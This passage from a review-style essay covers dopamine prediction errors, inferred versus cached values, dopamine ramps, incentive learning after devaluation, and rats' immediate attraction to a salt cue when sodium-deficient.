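This looks like a prediction error based on inferred value, but later work from the same laboratory makes that interpretation less certain. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, Sharpe, Batchelor and Schoenbaum (2017) tested whether rats would press a lever just to produce a cue, as they normally do for a cue that has value, even after the food has been devalued. In one experiment, 22 rats had sensory preconditioning. They pressed no more for A than for C, although they pressed for B and later went to the food cup when they heard A. In the other, 15 rats had the same training in the second-order sequence, with the food training before the cue pairings. These rats pressed for A about as much as for B.

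So the order of training determines whether A gains a cached value, as the temporal-difference rule predicts. It is less clear what the dopamine neurons responded to in the earlier experiment. Langdon and colleagues suggest that A brings B to mind and that the neurons respond to B's cached value. Sharpe and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that the response signals surprise about which event is coming and has nothing to do with value.

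Other results show that dopamine does respond to such surprises. Costa and colleagues measured dopamine release in the striatum while rats first experienced the pairs of neutral cues. Each cue caused a burst of dopamine that shrank with repetition, and it shrank faster for the second cue in each pair, which the rats could predict. When the researchers reversed the order in another five rats, the burst for the cue that had come second returned at once. Langdon and colleagues describe an experiment in which silencing dopamine neurons during the neutral pairs stopped rats from learning the connection between the cues. Based on such results, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) argue in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* that dopamine does more than attach cached values to cues.

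If they are right, the fixed reward signal controls even less of learning than the standard formula suggests. A rat learns that A leads to B on trials where r and every value are 0. That knowledge later determines what the rat expects from A, so if it is wrong, the inferred value will be wrong too.

### Blocking second-order learning

Bootstrapping requires the dopamine response to a cue to train the value of whatever came before it. In 2020, Schoenbaum's laboratory and researchers at Concordia University tested this with second-order conditioning. Sixteen rats learned that a visual cue came before food. Then, in trials without food, they heard one of two new sounds before the visual cue. After one sound, a laser silenced the rats' dopamine neurons for two and a half seconds around the start of the visual cue. After the other, the laser came on a couple of minutes later. In the final test,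 the rats looked for food less after the first sound than after the second.

The dopamine response to the visual cue seems to be an error that trains earlier predictions. The silencing result alone could also mean that the response carries the cue's value, and that silencing it made the cue worthless for the moment, but the researchers ruled this out with a blocking experiment in the same rats. They presented the visual cue together with a new sound, followed by food, and silenced the dopamine neurons as the cue began. If the silencing had removed the rats' expectation of food, the food would have surprised them and they would have learned about the new sound. They learned no more about it than about a sound they heard without the silencing.

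Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, find the design compelling but note two gaps. The researchers did not record from the neurons they silenced, and a value signal could have recovered after the laser was switched off, in time to block learning about the sound. Second-order conditioning may also link the sound directly to going to the food cup, in which case the sound need not have any value. The lever pressing that Sharpe and colleagues observed makes this less likely to be the full explanation.

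Jeong and colleagues found that mice learned about an early cue even when dopamine was suppressed from the second cue until the reward. This seems to conflict with the second-order result, but the mice still received sugar water at the end of each trial, so they had another source of learning. The rats in the second-order experiment had no food to learn from. Bootstrapping may be one of several ways cues gain value, and may be easiest to see when the others are unavailable.

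### Inferred values that train cached ones

If dopamine neurons respond to inferred value, and their response to one event trains the cached value of the event before, then inferred values can train cached ones. In 2026, researchers proposed this version of the prediction error:

error = r + γV_NET(next) − V_TD(now)

V_TD is the cached value. V_NET is k × inferred value + (1 − k) × cached value, where k ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how much the brain relies on inference. As in the basic rule, the cached value of the current situation then changes by α × error.

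Inferred value enters only the first part of the formula, the target that the cached value moves towards. The target should be the best estimate available, so it makes sense to include anything the animal has inferred. The part after the minus sign is the cached value alone, because the error is used to correct the cached value and so has to measure how far that value is from the target.

Suppose a rat correctly infers that a doorway and the room beyond it are both worth 1, but both cached values are 0. With k = 0.5 and γ = 1, the room's V_NET is 0.5. The error on entering the room is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the doorway's cached value starts to rise. If the formula subtracted the doorway's V_NET instead, the error would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the doorway's cached value would stay at 0 on that step even though the rat had already inferred that the doorway was worth 1. In the researchers' simulations,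 a learner that used inferred values in both terms of the formula was slower than one that didn't use them.

### Dopamine ramps

The researchers designed the model to explain a puzzle about dopamine. When a rat runs towards food that it knows is there, dopamine in the lower striatum often climbs steadily until the rat arrives. A prediction error should be near 0 on a familiar route, because nothing is surprising.

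In the model, the climb occurs because inference is faster than caching. Take three places in order on the way to food, with γ = 0.8, inferred values of 0.64, 0.8 and 1, and all cached values still at 0. With k = 0.5, the errors on entering the three places are 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.256, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the error grows as the rat approaches the food. Once the cached values have caught up, the error on moving from the first place to the second is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.64 = 0, and the ramp is gone. The rat can behave like an expert long before that, because inferred values can guide it.

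Two sets of recordings fit this account well. Guru and colleagues (2020) recorded from mice running back and forth along a track with a large reward at one end and a small one at the other. Ramps appeared within a few runs of the first rewards, faded over many sessions and returned when the reward locations changed. Krausz and colleagues (2023) recorded from rats in a maze where several routes led to each goal. Finding food at a goal made the next ramp towards it steeper, and finding none made it shallower, even if the rat came back by a different route. Cached values alone cannot explain this, because one reward would change only the values of places the rat had just passed through. A rat that infers each place's value from the goal and its distance can update values across the whole maze at once.

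However, the model has not passed an independent test. The researchers chose its settings and showed that it could reproduce existing recordings. They fixed k at 0.5 for simplicity and did not explain how the brain infers values or decides how far to trust them. They did make testable predictions, including that silencing the pathway from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons would eliminate ramps.

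There are also rival explanations. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) suggests that cached values decay and must be constantly refreshed, and that ramps fade as the animal changes how it represents the track. In the experiment by Floeder and colleagues, mice heard a tone that changed steadily in pitch before sugar water arrived. Dopamine ramped up when the average gap between trials was 8 seconds but not when it was 55 seconds, and when the gap was changed, the ramps appeared or disappeared within a day. The 2026 formula does not include this gap. But Floeder and colleagues acknowledge that their own account does not straightforwardly predict that ramps fade on a familiar track.

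The lever experiment is also a problem for the formula if it is meant to apply everywhere. If A has an inferred value, pressing a lever that produces A should give a positive error, and the rats should learn to press it more, but they did not. The researchers expect inferred values to contribute mainly when an animal is heading for a known goal and can judge how far away it is, so the model may not apply to a preconditioned sound in a box.

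### A false belief about food

The formula would work the same way if the inference were mistaken. Suppose a rat in a doorway wrongly believes the next room contains food. The room's inferred value is 1, all cached values are 0, r = 0, γ = 1 and k = 0.5. As the rat enters the room, V_NET(next) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the error is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = +0.5. With α = 0.5, the doorway's cached value rises to 0.25, even though the rat has received no reward there and its innate response to food is normal.

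The rat then searches the room and finds nothing. One might expect a negative error to undo the damage, but the formula subtracts only the room's cached value, which is still 0. The error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0, and the doorway keeps its 0.25. (A recording of dopamine at such a moment would be a good test of the model, since a clear dip would count against it.)

If the rat concludes that the room is empty, the room's inferred value drops to 0. On the next visit, the error on entering is 0 + 0 − 0.25 = −0.25, and the doorway's value falls to 0.125. It halves again on each later visit. The correction therefore starts one visit late, and if the rat stays away, the doorway's value stays at 0.25 even though the rat knows there is no food.

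If the rat keeps believing in the food, perhaps because it always turns back before searching the room, the doorway's value climbs towards 0.5. The corridor before the doorway has a target of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and the place before that has a target of 0.875. The cached values furthest from the room come closest to the false belief, because each one moves towards the average of the belief and the next place's value, which the belief has already inflated.

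### How far and for how long

When r is 0 and γ is no more than 1, each target is at most a weighted average of estimates the brain already holds. As long as each situation has its own stored value, bootstrapping can therefore spread an error through a whole maze but cannot make it larger than the largest wrong estimate, here the mistaken 1.

The size of the error also depends on the learning rate. The example used α = 0.5 to keep the numbers simple, but most of the 2026 simulations used 0.01 for cached values and 0.5 for inferred ones. With those rates, a rat that searched the empty room on every visit would halve its belief each time, and the doorway's cached value would never reach 0.01. A brief mistake about a place the animal can easily check would therefore do almost no harm. If the rat held the belief for hundreds of visits, the doorway's cached value could come close to 0.5, and after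 the rat gave up the belief, half of the error would take about 70 more visits to remove.

There is less evidence on how long such values last in real animals. In the second-order experiment by Sharpe and colleagues, A gained its value over 12 pairings without food. After two half-hour sessions of lever pressing, also without food, the rats still went to the food cup more for A than for the control cue.

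## Rats that must taste a food to learn its new value

An inferred value depends on knowing what an action leads to and how good that outcome is. The rat that expected food in an empty room was wrong about what it would find. A rat can also be right that a lever gives sugar but wrong about how good sugar is now, because it last ate sugar when it was less hungry, or before sugar made it ill. In many experiments, these rats keep working for the food according to its old value until they have eaten it in their new state. Psychologists call the resulting change in value *incentive learning*.

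### Changes in hunger and thirst

In 1992, the psychologist Bernard Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food that was new to them. He then made them hungry and gave them the lever again, but it no longer delivered food. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) recounts that hunger had no detectable effect on how often the rats pressed unless they had eaten the food while hungry before the test, in which case they pressed significantly more. Likewise, rats trained hungry and tested full pressed less only if they had already eaten the food when full. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues replicated this last result in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*.

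Lopez and Paredes-Olay ran a similar experiment with thirst. Their rats learned to press for a flavoured solution while they had free access to water. In separate sessions in another room, half the rats drank the solution when thirsty and half when not. Half of each set were then thirsty during the test, which made four groups of seven. Rats that were thirsty in the test and had drunk the solution when thirsty pressed more than the other three groups. Thirsty rats that had never drunk it when thirsty pressed about as little as rats that were not thirsty.

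Balleine and Anthony Dickinson also switched rats from one need to another. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They were then tested while thirsty, when the lever and chain no longer delivered anything. Sugar water would have relieved their thirst, yet they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain. Other rats that had previously received both rewards while thirsty, with no lever or chain in the cage, strongly preferred the lever. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* calls this lack of direct sensitivity to bodily need one of the most striking features of actions learned for a reward.

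*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay that applies Byrnes's two-subsystem framework to these results, describes one exception, in which thirsty rats pressed more for sugar water straight away if it was dilute enough. Dickinson and Balleine also found this, and suggested that weak sugar water tastes much like plain water, which the rats had drunk when thirsty all their lives. If so, the rats had already learned the value of that taste when thirsty.

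### Why the lever delivers nothing in the test

The lever gives no food in the test, so the rat cannot learn the food's new value by tasting it there. Lopez and Paredes-Olay showed how much this matters by turning the reward back on after their test. The two thirsty groups then pressed at similar rates, and both pressed faster than the rats that were not thirsty. The solution was evidently equally rewarding to both thirsty groups, so the earlier difference between them must have come from what the rats expected.

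The tasting sessions also show that the pressing was not a habit. Under the temporal-difference rule, the lever's cached value changes only when the rat uses the lever, and there was no lever in the room where these rats drank. Drinking there must have changed the outcome value, which the rats later combined with their knowledge of what the lever gives. (After very long training, rats may keep pressing even when they have tasted the food in its new state.)

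Suppose a pellet gives a reward of 1 to a hungry rat and 0.2 to a full one. A rat trained while hungry stores an outcome value of 1. When the rat is full, the reward drops to 0.2, but the stored value is still 1, so the rat presses the lever as before. Once it has eaten some pellets while full, it learns a value of 0.2 for that state and presses less. Dickinson and Balleine's theory holds that rats learn what a food is worth in each bodily state, so the rat can keep the old value for when it is hungry. The rule that turns a pellet and a bodily state into reward stays fixed throughout.

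### A food that caused illness

Illness can devalue a food without any change in hunger. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then gave them pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A comparison group got the same pellets and injections at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets than the comparison group and pressed the lever less in a test without pellets.

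The repeated pairings could have made the pellets a signal for illness, but they also let the rats taste the pellets again after they had been ill. Balleine and Dickinson (1991) removed this second taste by pairing sugar water with illness only once. Thirsty rats pressed for sugar water in a single session and received one injection, either immediately or after a delay. If the sugar water had simply become a signal for illness, one effective pairing should have reduced pressing. Instead, pressing fell only in rats that drank the sugar water again between the illness and the test.

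*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) explains this as learning in two steps. The illness first creates a latent link between the taste and the feeling of sickness. When the rat next tastes the sugar water, this link makes the taste unpleasant, and the rat learns only then that the drink is no longer worth working for.

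### The lever and the flap

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, the food lay behind a flap that the rats had to push open. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but did not go through the flap. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but pushed the flap often. The illness experiments gave the same result. The same rat, in the same session, acted on the food's old value at the lever and its new value at the flap.

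This may explain an apparently contradictory result from the early 1990s. The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that pairing a food with illness just once reduced rats' lever pressing and chain pulling, even though they had not tasted the food again. His cages had no flap, so the lever or chain was the last thing a rat had to operate before reaching the food.

Balleine and colleagues tested whether an action's position in the sequence makes the difference. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order for water, with no flap in the way. Half the rats had to press a lever and then pull a chain, and the other half did the reverse. The rats then had one session with sugar water. Eight received an injection of lithium chloride straight afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the drink. In a test without reward the next day, the rats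 injected straight away performed the second action less than the others, but performed the first action just as often.

In a second experiment, all 16 rats got the injection straight away. Half then drank sugar water again, with the lever and chain removed, and half drank plain water. The rats that had tasted the sugar water performed the first action less than the others. The second action was equally infrequent in both groups. The groups were small, but the results match those of an earlier experiment in which the researchers changed rats' hunger instead of making them ill.

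Balleine and colleagues favour an explanation with two separate processes. When the rat is close to the food, the sight of the lever or chain motivates it directly, through its association with the food, and this effect changes as soon as the food loses its appeal. Earlier actions depend on the stored outcome value. In support, they cite a study in which a cue for food increased the second action in a sequence but not the first. They also cite evidence that damage to the shell (outer part) of the nucleus accumbens stopped cues from boosting lever pressing but left rats sensitive to devaluation, while damage to the core did the opposite.

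They also consider a simpler explanation, in which the rat links the first action to a vaguer idea of the outcome than it links to the second action. Illness might at first make the rat averse to only the most vivid features of the drink, and tasting it again could spread the aversion to the rest. Their experiments do not rule this out.

The essay on Byrnes's framework proposes a different mechanism, in which the innate circuits respond to learned predictions of specific bodily events, such as salivation or nausea. These predictions are strong only when the event is seconds away. At the flap, a full rat strongly predicts food, and its innate circuits can respond to that prediction according to its present state. At the lever, the prediction is too weak, so the rat relies on a general estimate of value that reaches further ahead but is out of date. This mechanism would also help explain why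 rats short of salt approach a cue for salt at once, since that cue came just before the taste.

The essay illustrates the idea with Dickinson's experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close enough to see it, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. According to a note added to the essay in January 2026, this account is too simple for humans, because even the thought of watermelon might turn a person's stomach after such an experience.

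If innate circuits can correct a learned value at the flap, they guarantee something about behaviour as well as training. They can stop a full rat from eating food it does not need, but not from working for that food.

### Where the brain keeps outcome values

The insular cortex, folded into the side of the brain, includes an area that processes taste. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000), Balleine and Dickinson report damaging this area in rats. The rats still learned to press a lever and pull a chain, and they learned which action gave which food. But eating the food while full did not affect their later behaviour in a test without food. When the test did provide food, the deficit disappeared. Apparently, the rats could respond to the food's value when they tasted it but could not use a memory of that value.

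Another region seems to store the value. Parkes and Balleine (2013), in *Incentive memory*, conclude that the basolateral amygdala encodes outcome values and that the insular cortex retrieves them when the rat chooses. According to Parkes, Bradfield and Balleine (2015), in *Interaction of insular cortex and ventral striatum*, the insular cortex works with the ventral striatum to retrieve these values.

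In 2019, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, traced part of the circuit between the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex. They trained rats that had gone only four hours without food to press one lever to make a second appear, and then to press the second for sugar water. Later, with no levers present, some rats drank sugar water after four hours without food and others after 20 hours. All the rats were hungry when tested the next day, but only those that had already drunk sugar water while hungry pressed the first lever more than before.

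Sensors in the basolateral amygdala detected a burst of glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons, when a rat drank sugar water in the unfamiliar hungry state. They detected no such burst when it drank in a familiar state, even if that state was hunger. The researchers then silenced the fibres that reach the amygdala from two parts of the orbitofrontal cortex. Silencing the fibres from the lateral (outer) part prevented the later rise in pressing if done while the rats drank, but not if done during the test. Silencing those from the medial (inner) part prevented the rise only if done during the test. The lateral fibres therefore seem to help store a new value, and the medial ones to help retrieve it.

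The researchers also created a false value by stimulating the lateral fibres each time a rat drank sugar water in its usual, fairly full state, when it had nothing new to learn. The next day, in the same state and without stimulation, the rats pressed much more than before. Stimulation while they ate a different food did not have this effect, so the stimulation had not simply made the cage more exciting. The rats had not licked the sugar water any faster during the stimulation, which suggests that it tasted no better to them. The outcome value had therefore drifted upward, though artificially, without any change in the drink or the rats' need for it.

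These results do not settle how the two regions divide the work, and a scheme in which one stores the value and the other reads it is probably too simple. In some earlier experiments, rats could use a food's new value without the basolateral amygdala. The 2019 researchers point out that those experiments lowered the value temporarily, by feeding the rats just before the test, whereas theirs raised it and tested the rats at least a day later. *Foraging with the frontal cortex*, a review that compares species, reports that lesion studies and experiments on single pathways disagree about which connections matter. Sias, Morse and colleagues (2021), in *A bidirectional corticoamygdala circuit for the encoding and retrieval*, describe communication in both directions between the two regions, which supports detailed memories of particular rewards.

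### Learning a new value with dopamine blocked

If dopamine carries the prediction error that trains values, blocking it should prevent a rat from learning a food's new value. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues tested this with flupenthixol, a drug that blocks the two main types of dopamine receptor, in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* (2011). They first confirmed in 16 rats that the dose worked. A sound that had accompanied sugar water normally made the rats visit the food cup and press a lever more often, and the drug abolished both effects.

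They then trained other rats to press for sugar water when the rats had gone three hours without food. Later, after 23 hours without food, the rats drank it without having to press. Before this drinking session, 16 rats had the drug and 16 had salt water. Hunger made the salt-water group visit the food cup more often, and the drug prevented this increase. The drug did not affect licking, which was faster in both groups when the rats were hungrier. The next day, with no drug and no reward, both groups pressed more than they did after drinking the sugar water in their usual state.

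So the rats learned the new outcome value while the drug was blocking their dopamine receptors. Wassum and colleagues acknowledge that the block may have been incomplete because they tested the rats soon after the injection, but it was strong enough to abolish the effect of cues. Their earlier work suggests that this learning depends instead on opioid receptors in the basolateral amygdala. If they are right, the formula for the prediction error leaves out one way reward trains the brain, and even a perfectly accurate dopamine signal would not keep outcome values up to date.

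Licking is only an indirect measure of the innate response, but it tracked the rats' hunger as soon as they had sugar water to drink. The innate circuits would have responded appropriately to the sugar water all along, but they had no taste to respond to until the rats drank it, and the stored value stayed the same until then.

### How fast the correction comes

The old value does not last long once the rats taste the food again. When Balleine and colleagues turned the sugar water back on after their first experiment, the rats injected straight after first drinking it at first worked for it as hard as those injected six hours later, but they quickly cut down on both actions within the 30-minute session.

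A rat that overvalues a food can easily correct the mistake by tasting it, because it works for the food and soon eats it. If a rat undervalues a food because it has eaten it only when full, it will work less for that food when hungry and may take longer to discover the mistake. In the experiments on thirst, rats that undervalued a solution still pressed the lever now and then, and they caught up once the lever delivered the solution again. A rat that had stopped pressing altogether would have had to come across the solution some other way.

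## Rats that seek salt they have only ever found disgusting

If a rat has eaten a food only when full, hunger usually won't make it work harder for that food until it has eaten the food while hungry. Salt seems to be an exception. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to avoid a lever that came before a disgusting salt taste, then made them short of salt for the first time. The rats went straight to the lever, although they had not yet tasted salt while short of it. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that fixed innate circuits protect only the training signal, because they seem to have overridden a learned value before the rats acted on it.

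### The Dead Sea salt experiment

Robinson and Berridge fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths, because rats will not normally drink very strong salt solution. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the rat then received a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

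One night the researchers injected the rats with a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic severe sodium loss. The next day they presented the levers again, without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats approached it and were soon grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it over 1,000% more than on any previous day. Their response to the sugar lever did not change and they still ignored the control lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active or more interested in levers in general. More than 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws when the salt lever was out, as rats do when something tastes good.

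Later that day, the researchers let the salt solution follow the lever again. The rats now showed about 40 times as many signs of enjoying it as on any earlier day, but the lever became no more attractive than it had been before they tasted the salt. In the experiments on incentive learning, by contrast, the animals' behavior changed only after such a taste.

Five days later, when the rats' sodium was back to normal, they partly returned to avoiding the lever. They had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they liked it, so a value based on their latest experience should have stayed high. That pleasant experience may be why they did not avoid the lever as much as before.

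Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that learning to approach the sugar lever may have made it easier for the rats to find another lever attractive. The experiment was also small. But older studies with different cues had similar results. In some, rats short of salt drank more of an almond or banana flavour they had previously tasted with salt, and in others they returned to a place where they had found salt.

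### Activity in the brain

The researchers put 21 other rats through matching procedures and measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. In salt-deficient rats that saw the salt lever, Fos in one part of the nucleus accumbens was 1,700% higher than in rats with normal sodium. In the ventral tegmental area, which contains many dopamine neurons, it was more than 450% higher. Salt deficiency without the lever raised Fos less and in fewer places.

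Fos builds up over many minutes, so these measurements cannot show whether the activity caused the approach or resulted from it. The measurement in the ventral tegmental area did not distinguish dopamine neurons from other cells. The increase in the orbitofrontal cortex exceeded 333% but was not statistically significant (p = 0.111), although Dayan and Berridge later listed this region among those with greatly increased activity.

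The orbitofrontal cortex may not be necessary. Dayan and Berridge cite a 1982 study in which rats without a neocortex still changed their response to what they had learned about salt once they needed salt. But the brainstem alone is not enough. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman (2018) report in *Parallels and Overlap* that rats whose brainstem was cut off from the forebrain neither drank more salt solution nor showed more signs of enjoying it after losing sodium. So the necessary circuits probably include parts of the forebrain beneath the cortex, such as the hypothalamus or the amygdala.

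### Why a stored value is not enough

Suppose the salt gives a reward of −1 in the normal state, so the lever's cached value after training is −1. Salt deficiency raises the reward to +1, but under the temporal-difference rule the lever's value changes only when the rat experiences the lever and what follows it. With α = 0.5, the first pairing in the new state gives an error of 1 − (−1) = 2 and raises the lever's value to 0. A second pairing raises it to 0.5. The rats in the experiment approached the lever before any pairing in the new state.

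Adding the rat's bodily state to its state representation does not explain why it seeks the salt. "Salt lever while short of salt" then counts as a new situation, and its value either starts at 0 or carries over from the familiar situation at −1. Inferring the lever's value from remembered outcomes does not explain the behavior either. The rat knows that the lever leads to salt, but its only memories of strong salt are unpleasant, so the inferred value is also −1.

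Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rat must predict the taste itself, separately from how good or bad it used to be. Something in the brain then evaluates the predicted taste according to the body's current need. This also explains why the rat's response changed only for the salt lever.

### Adjusting a learned value to the body's state

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, had already proposed a formula for this kind of change. They add a factor κ (kappa), which represents the current bodily state, to the value of a cue at the moment the animal meets it. The formula has two versions:

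value at the cue = κ × r + γV(next)

value at the cue = r + log κ + γV(next)

Here r is the learned value of the reward that the cue predicts. If the body is in the same state as during training, κ is 1 and both versions give the ordinary learned value. Multiplying works when a need makes a good thing better, but it cannot make a bad thing good, because κ is always positive. In one of their simulations, the learned value is −1.3 and κ rises as high as 5. Multiplying gives −6.5, which would make the lever more repellent. Adding log 5, which is about 1.6, gives +0.3, so the rat approaches.

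Allowing κ to be negative would reverse the sign of the values, but it would also reverse their order. If three strengths of salt solution have values of −3, −2 and −1, multiplying by −1 makes the nastiest one the best. Adding 4 instead gives 1, 2 and 3, which keeps them in order. Zhang and colleagues think real reversals usually keep the order, as when illness puts an animal off a whole group of foods but its old favourite remains the least bad.

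The stored value does not change in this model. When the body recovers, κ returns to 1 and the cue becomes repellent again, as the lever partly did. Each need also has its own κ, so a lack of salt does not make sugar more attractive. (The model also covers drugs that make cues for reward more attractive.)

Their evidence came from an earlier experiment with tones instead of levers. Neurons in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the output of the nucleus accumbens, normally fired strongly to a tone that came before sugar water but not to one that came before strong salt. The first time the rats were short of salt, these neurons fired at least as much to the salt tone as to the sugar tone, before the rats had tasted salt again. Rats cannot approach and nibble a tone as they can a lever, so this firing was not just a result of approaching the cue.

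Dayan and Berridge, one of whom helped devise the model, point out that it describes the change but does not explain how the brain makes it. The brain can apply the κ for salt only if it predicts that salt is coming, and a cached value does not contain that information.

*Reward Bases* (2024) proposes that the brain stores a separate prediction for each type of reward, then weights these predictions by current need and adds them up. Suppose the salt lever predicts 1 unit of salt and no sugar. If the weight for salt is −1 in the normal state and +1 in deficiency, the lever's value goes from −1 to +1 at once, although the stored prediction has not changed. So cached predictions can explain the result if they record which type of reward to expect instead of only how good it was. But if every action's value worked this way, rats would not need incentive learning.

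### Dopamine when the body lacks salt

Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens and found that a cue for salt triggered it only after rats had had extensive experience of salt when it was rewarding. From then on, the response to the cue depended on whether the rats currently needed salt. The response to the taste of salt, by contrast, changed as soon as the rats were salt-deficient, without any earlier experience of salt in that state. If dopamine carried the cue's new value, it should have surged the first time a deficient rat met the cue.

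This casts some doubt on the idea that dopamine made Robinson and Berridge's rats approach the lever. The ventral pallidum might respond to a cue's new value without a surge of dopamine, or the results might differ because the procedures did. Recording dopamine during the Dead Sea procedure would help to decide between these explanations.

Dopamine responses to cues for food and water are closer to what the κ model predicts. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), dopamine neurons in thirsty mice responded about twice as strongly to a cue for water as to a cue for food, and in hungry mice the food cue produced the larger response. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that feeding rats until they were full quickly reduced the dopamine response to a cue for food, without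 any new pairing of the cue with the food. Salt is a better test than food or water because laboratory animals have been hungry, thirsty and full many times, so they could have learned what food and water are worth in each state.

Findings on the taste of salt are more consistent. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) likewise reports that dopamine neurons respond differently to it when rats are deficient. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation* (2026), Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues gave deficient rats repeated squirts of salt solution. In the rats that had enough by the end, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before they stopped showing an appetite for the salt. The drop came only after they had received about as much sodium as deficient rats typically lose.

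### Reward as a return to balance

A fixed rule can produce both disgust and enjoyment from the same taste. Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, define reward as a reduction in the distance between the body's sodium level and its ideal level:

reward = distance before − distance after

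Suppose the ideal level is 10 and a squirt of salt adds 2. A rat at 6 moves to 8, so the distance falls from 4 to 2 and the reward is +2. A rat already at 10 moves to 12, and the reward is −2. (The full model raises the distance to a power.)

The body takes time to absorb salt, so the model estimates the benefit from the taste. This estimate has an innate starting value above zero, because dopamine responds to a deficient rat's first taste of salt. The model then adjusts the estimate as the animal experiences the real effect. Lithium chloride stimulates the same taste fibres that detect sodium. Rats short of sodium drink it as readily as table salt, and it triggers a similar dopamine response without correcting their deficiency, which makes it a natural case of gaming the reward. When Duriez and colleagues gave their simulated rats only lithium, the estimated benefit of the taste fell almost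 to zero and the rats largely stopped drinking it.

This model explains how the reward from salt changes, but not why the rats approached the lever. Its simulated rats learn the value of each action from the rewards that follow. If a simulated rat had learned not to drink while it had enough sodium, it discovered that drinking was worthwhile again only by trying it at random. To explain the lever, the model would have to apply its rule for the reward from salt to a taste that the rat only predicts.

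### Why salt cues change at once and other values do not

Robinson and Berridge think the difference is between cues and actions. A change in the body's state can make a cue attractive in itself, whereas choosing an action depends on remembering how good its outcome was. Rats short of salt for the first time should therefore approach a cue for salt but show no preference for an action that produces salt.

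A 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas supports this. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* describes a simplified version, in which the rats' cage had one door leading to salt water and another leading to plain water. For some rats, pressing a lever opened the salt door, and the water door occasionally opened by itself. For the others, it was the other way round. The researchers then made the rats salt-deficient, shut both doors and disconnected the lever. Salt deficiency increased pressing, and more so in rats that had tasted more salt during training, but rats whose lever had opened the salt door pressed just as often as rats whose lever had opened the water door.

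Dayan and Berridge consider another explanation, in which the rat can infer the new value of salt in both cases but trusts the inference less when it concerns an action, because it is also uncertain whether the action will produce the outcome. The rat may therefore rely on an old cached value until it tastes the outcome. If so, rats with weak cached values should not need the taste. Yet in Balleine and Dickinson's illness experiment, rats that had pressed for sugar water in only one session still had to taste it again before they pressed less. This counts against the explanation, though illness may work differently from a bodily need. Dayan and Berridge suggest disrupting the connections from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons to see whether the value of salt cues still changes at once. The results from rats without a neocortex suggest that it would.

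Byrnes's explanation depends on timing instead, as it did for the lever and the flap. In the Dead Sea experiment, the lever stayed out for eight seconds and the salt arrived just as the lever withdrew, so the innate circuits would have received a strong prediction of salt. Salt deficiency would not change this prediction, but it would change the innate response to it from "avoid" to "approach".

On this account, a pause of several seconds between the lever and the salt should weaken the effect, even though the lever would still be a cue. An action that immediately put salt into the rat's mouth should become attractive before the rat tastes salt again. The finding that rats stopped pushing the flap as soon as they were full fits this prediction, but it does not settle the question, because the flap is also a cue for food. Dayan and Berridge mention further evidence that distance matters. When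 a food loses its value, animals quickly respond less to a cue that came directly before it, but their response to a cue they learned about only through another cue changes less.

Byrnes explains the experiment with two doors in the same way. The walk to the door is too long for the rats to connect pressing the lever with tasting salt soon, but they have often been in the cage just before tasting it. Being in the cage therefore makes the innate circuits promote whatever the rat is thinking of doing, and pressing a lever is an obvious thing to do.

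He also raises a simpler explanation, which he thinks less likely. Laboratory rats may occasionally have been slightly short of salt while eating mildly salty food. If so, they could have learned that salt is good when they need it and applied this to the much stronger solution. Raising rats on a diet that never let their sodium fall would test this. If those rats still approached the lever, such learning could not be the reason.

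### How far innate correction reaches

If the usual interpretation is right, neither the reward rule nor the learned prediction of salt changed, yet the rats' behaviour reversed without new experience. The claim therefore needs an exception for cases where innate circuits can evaluate a predicted outcome before the animal acts.

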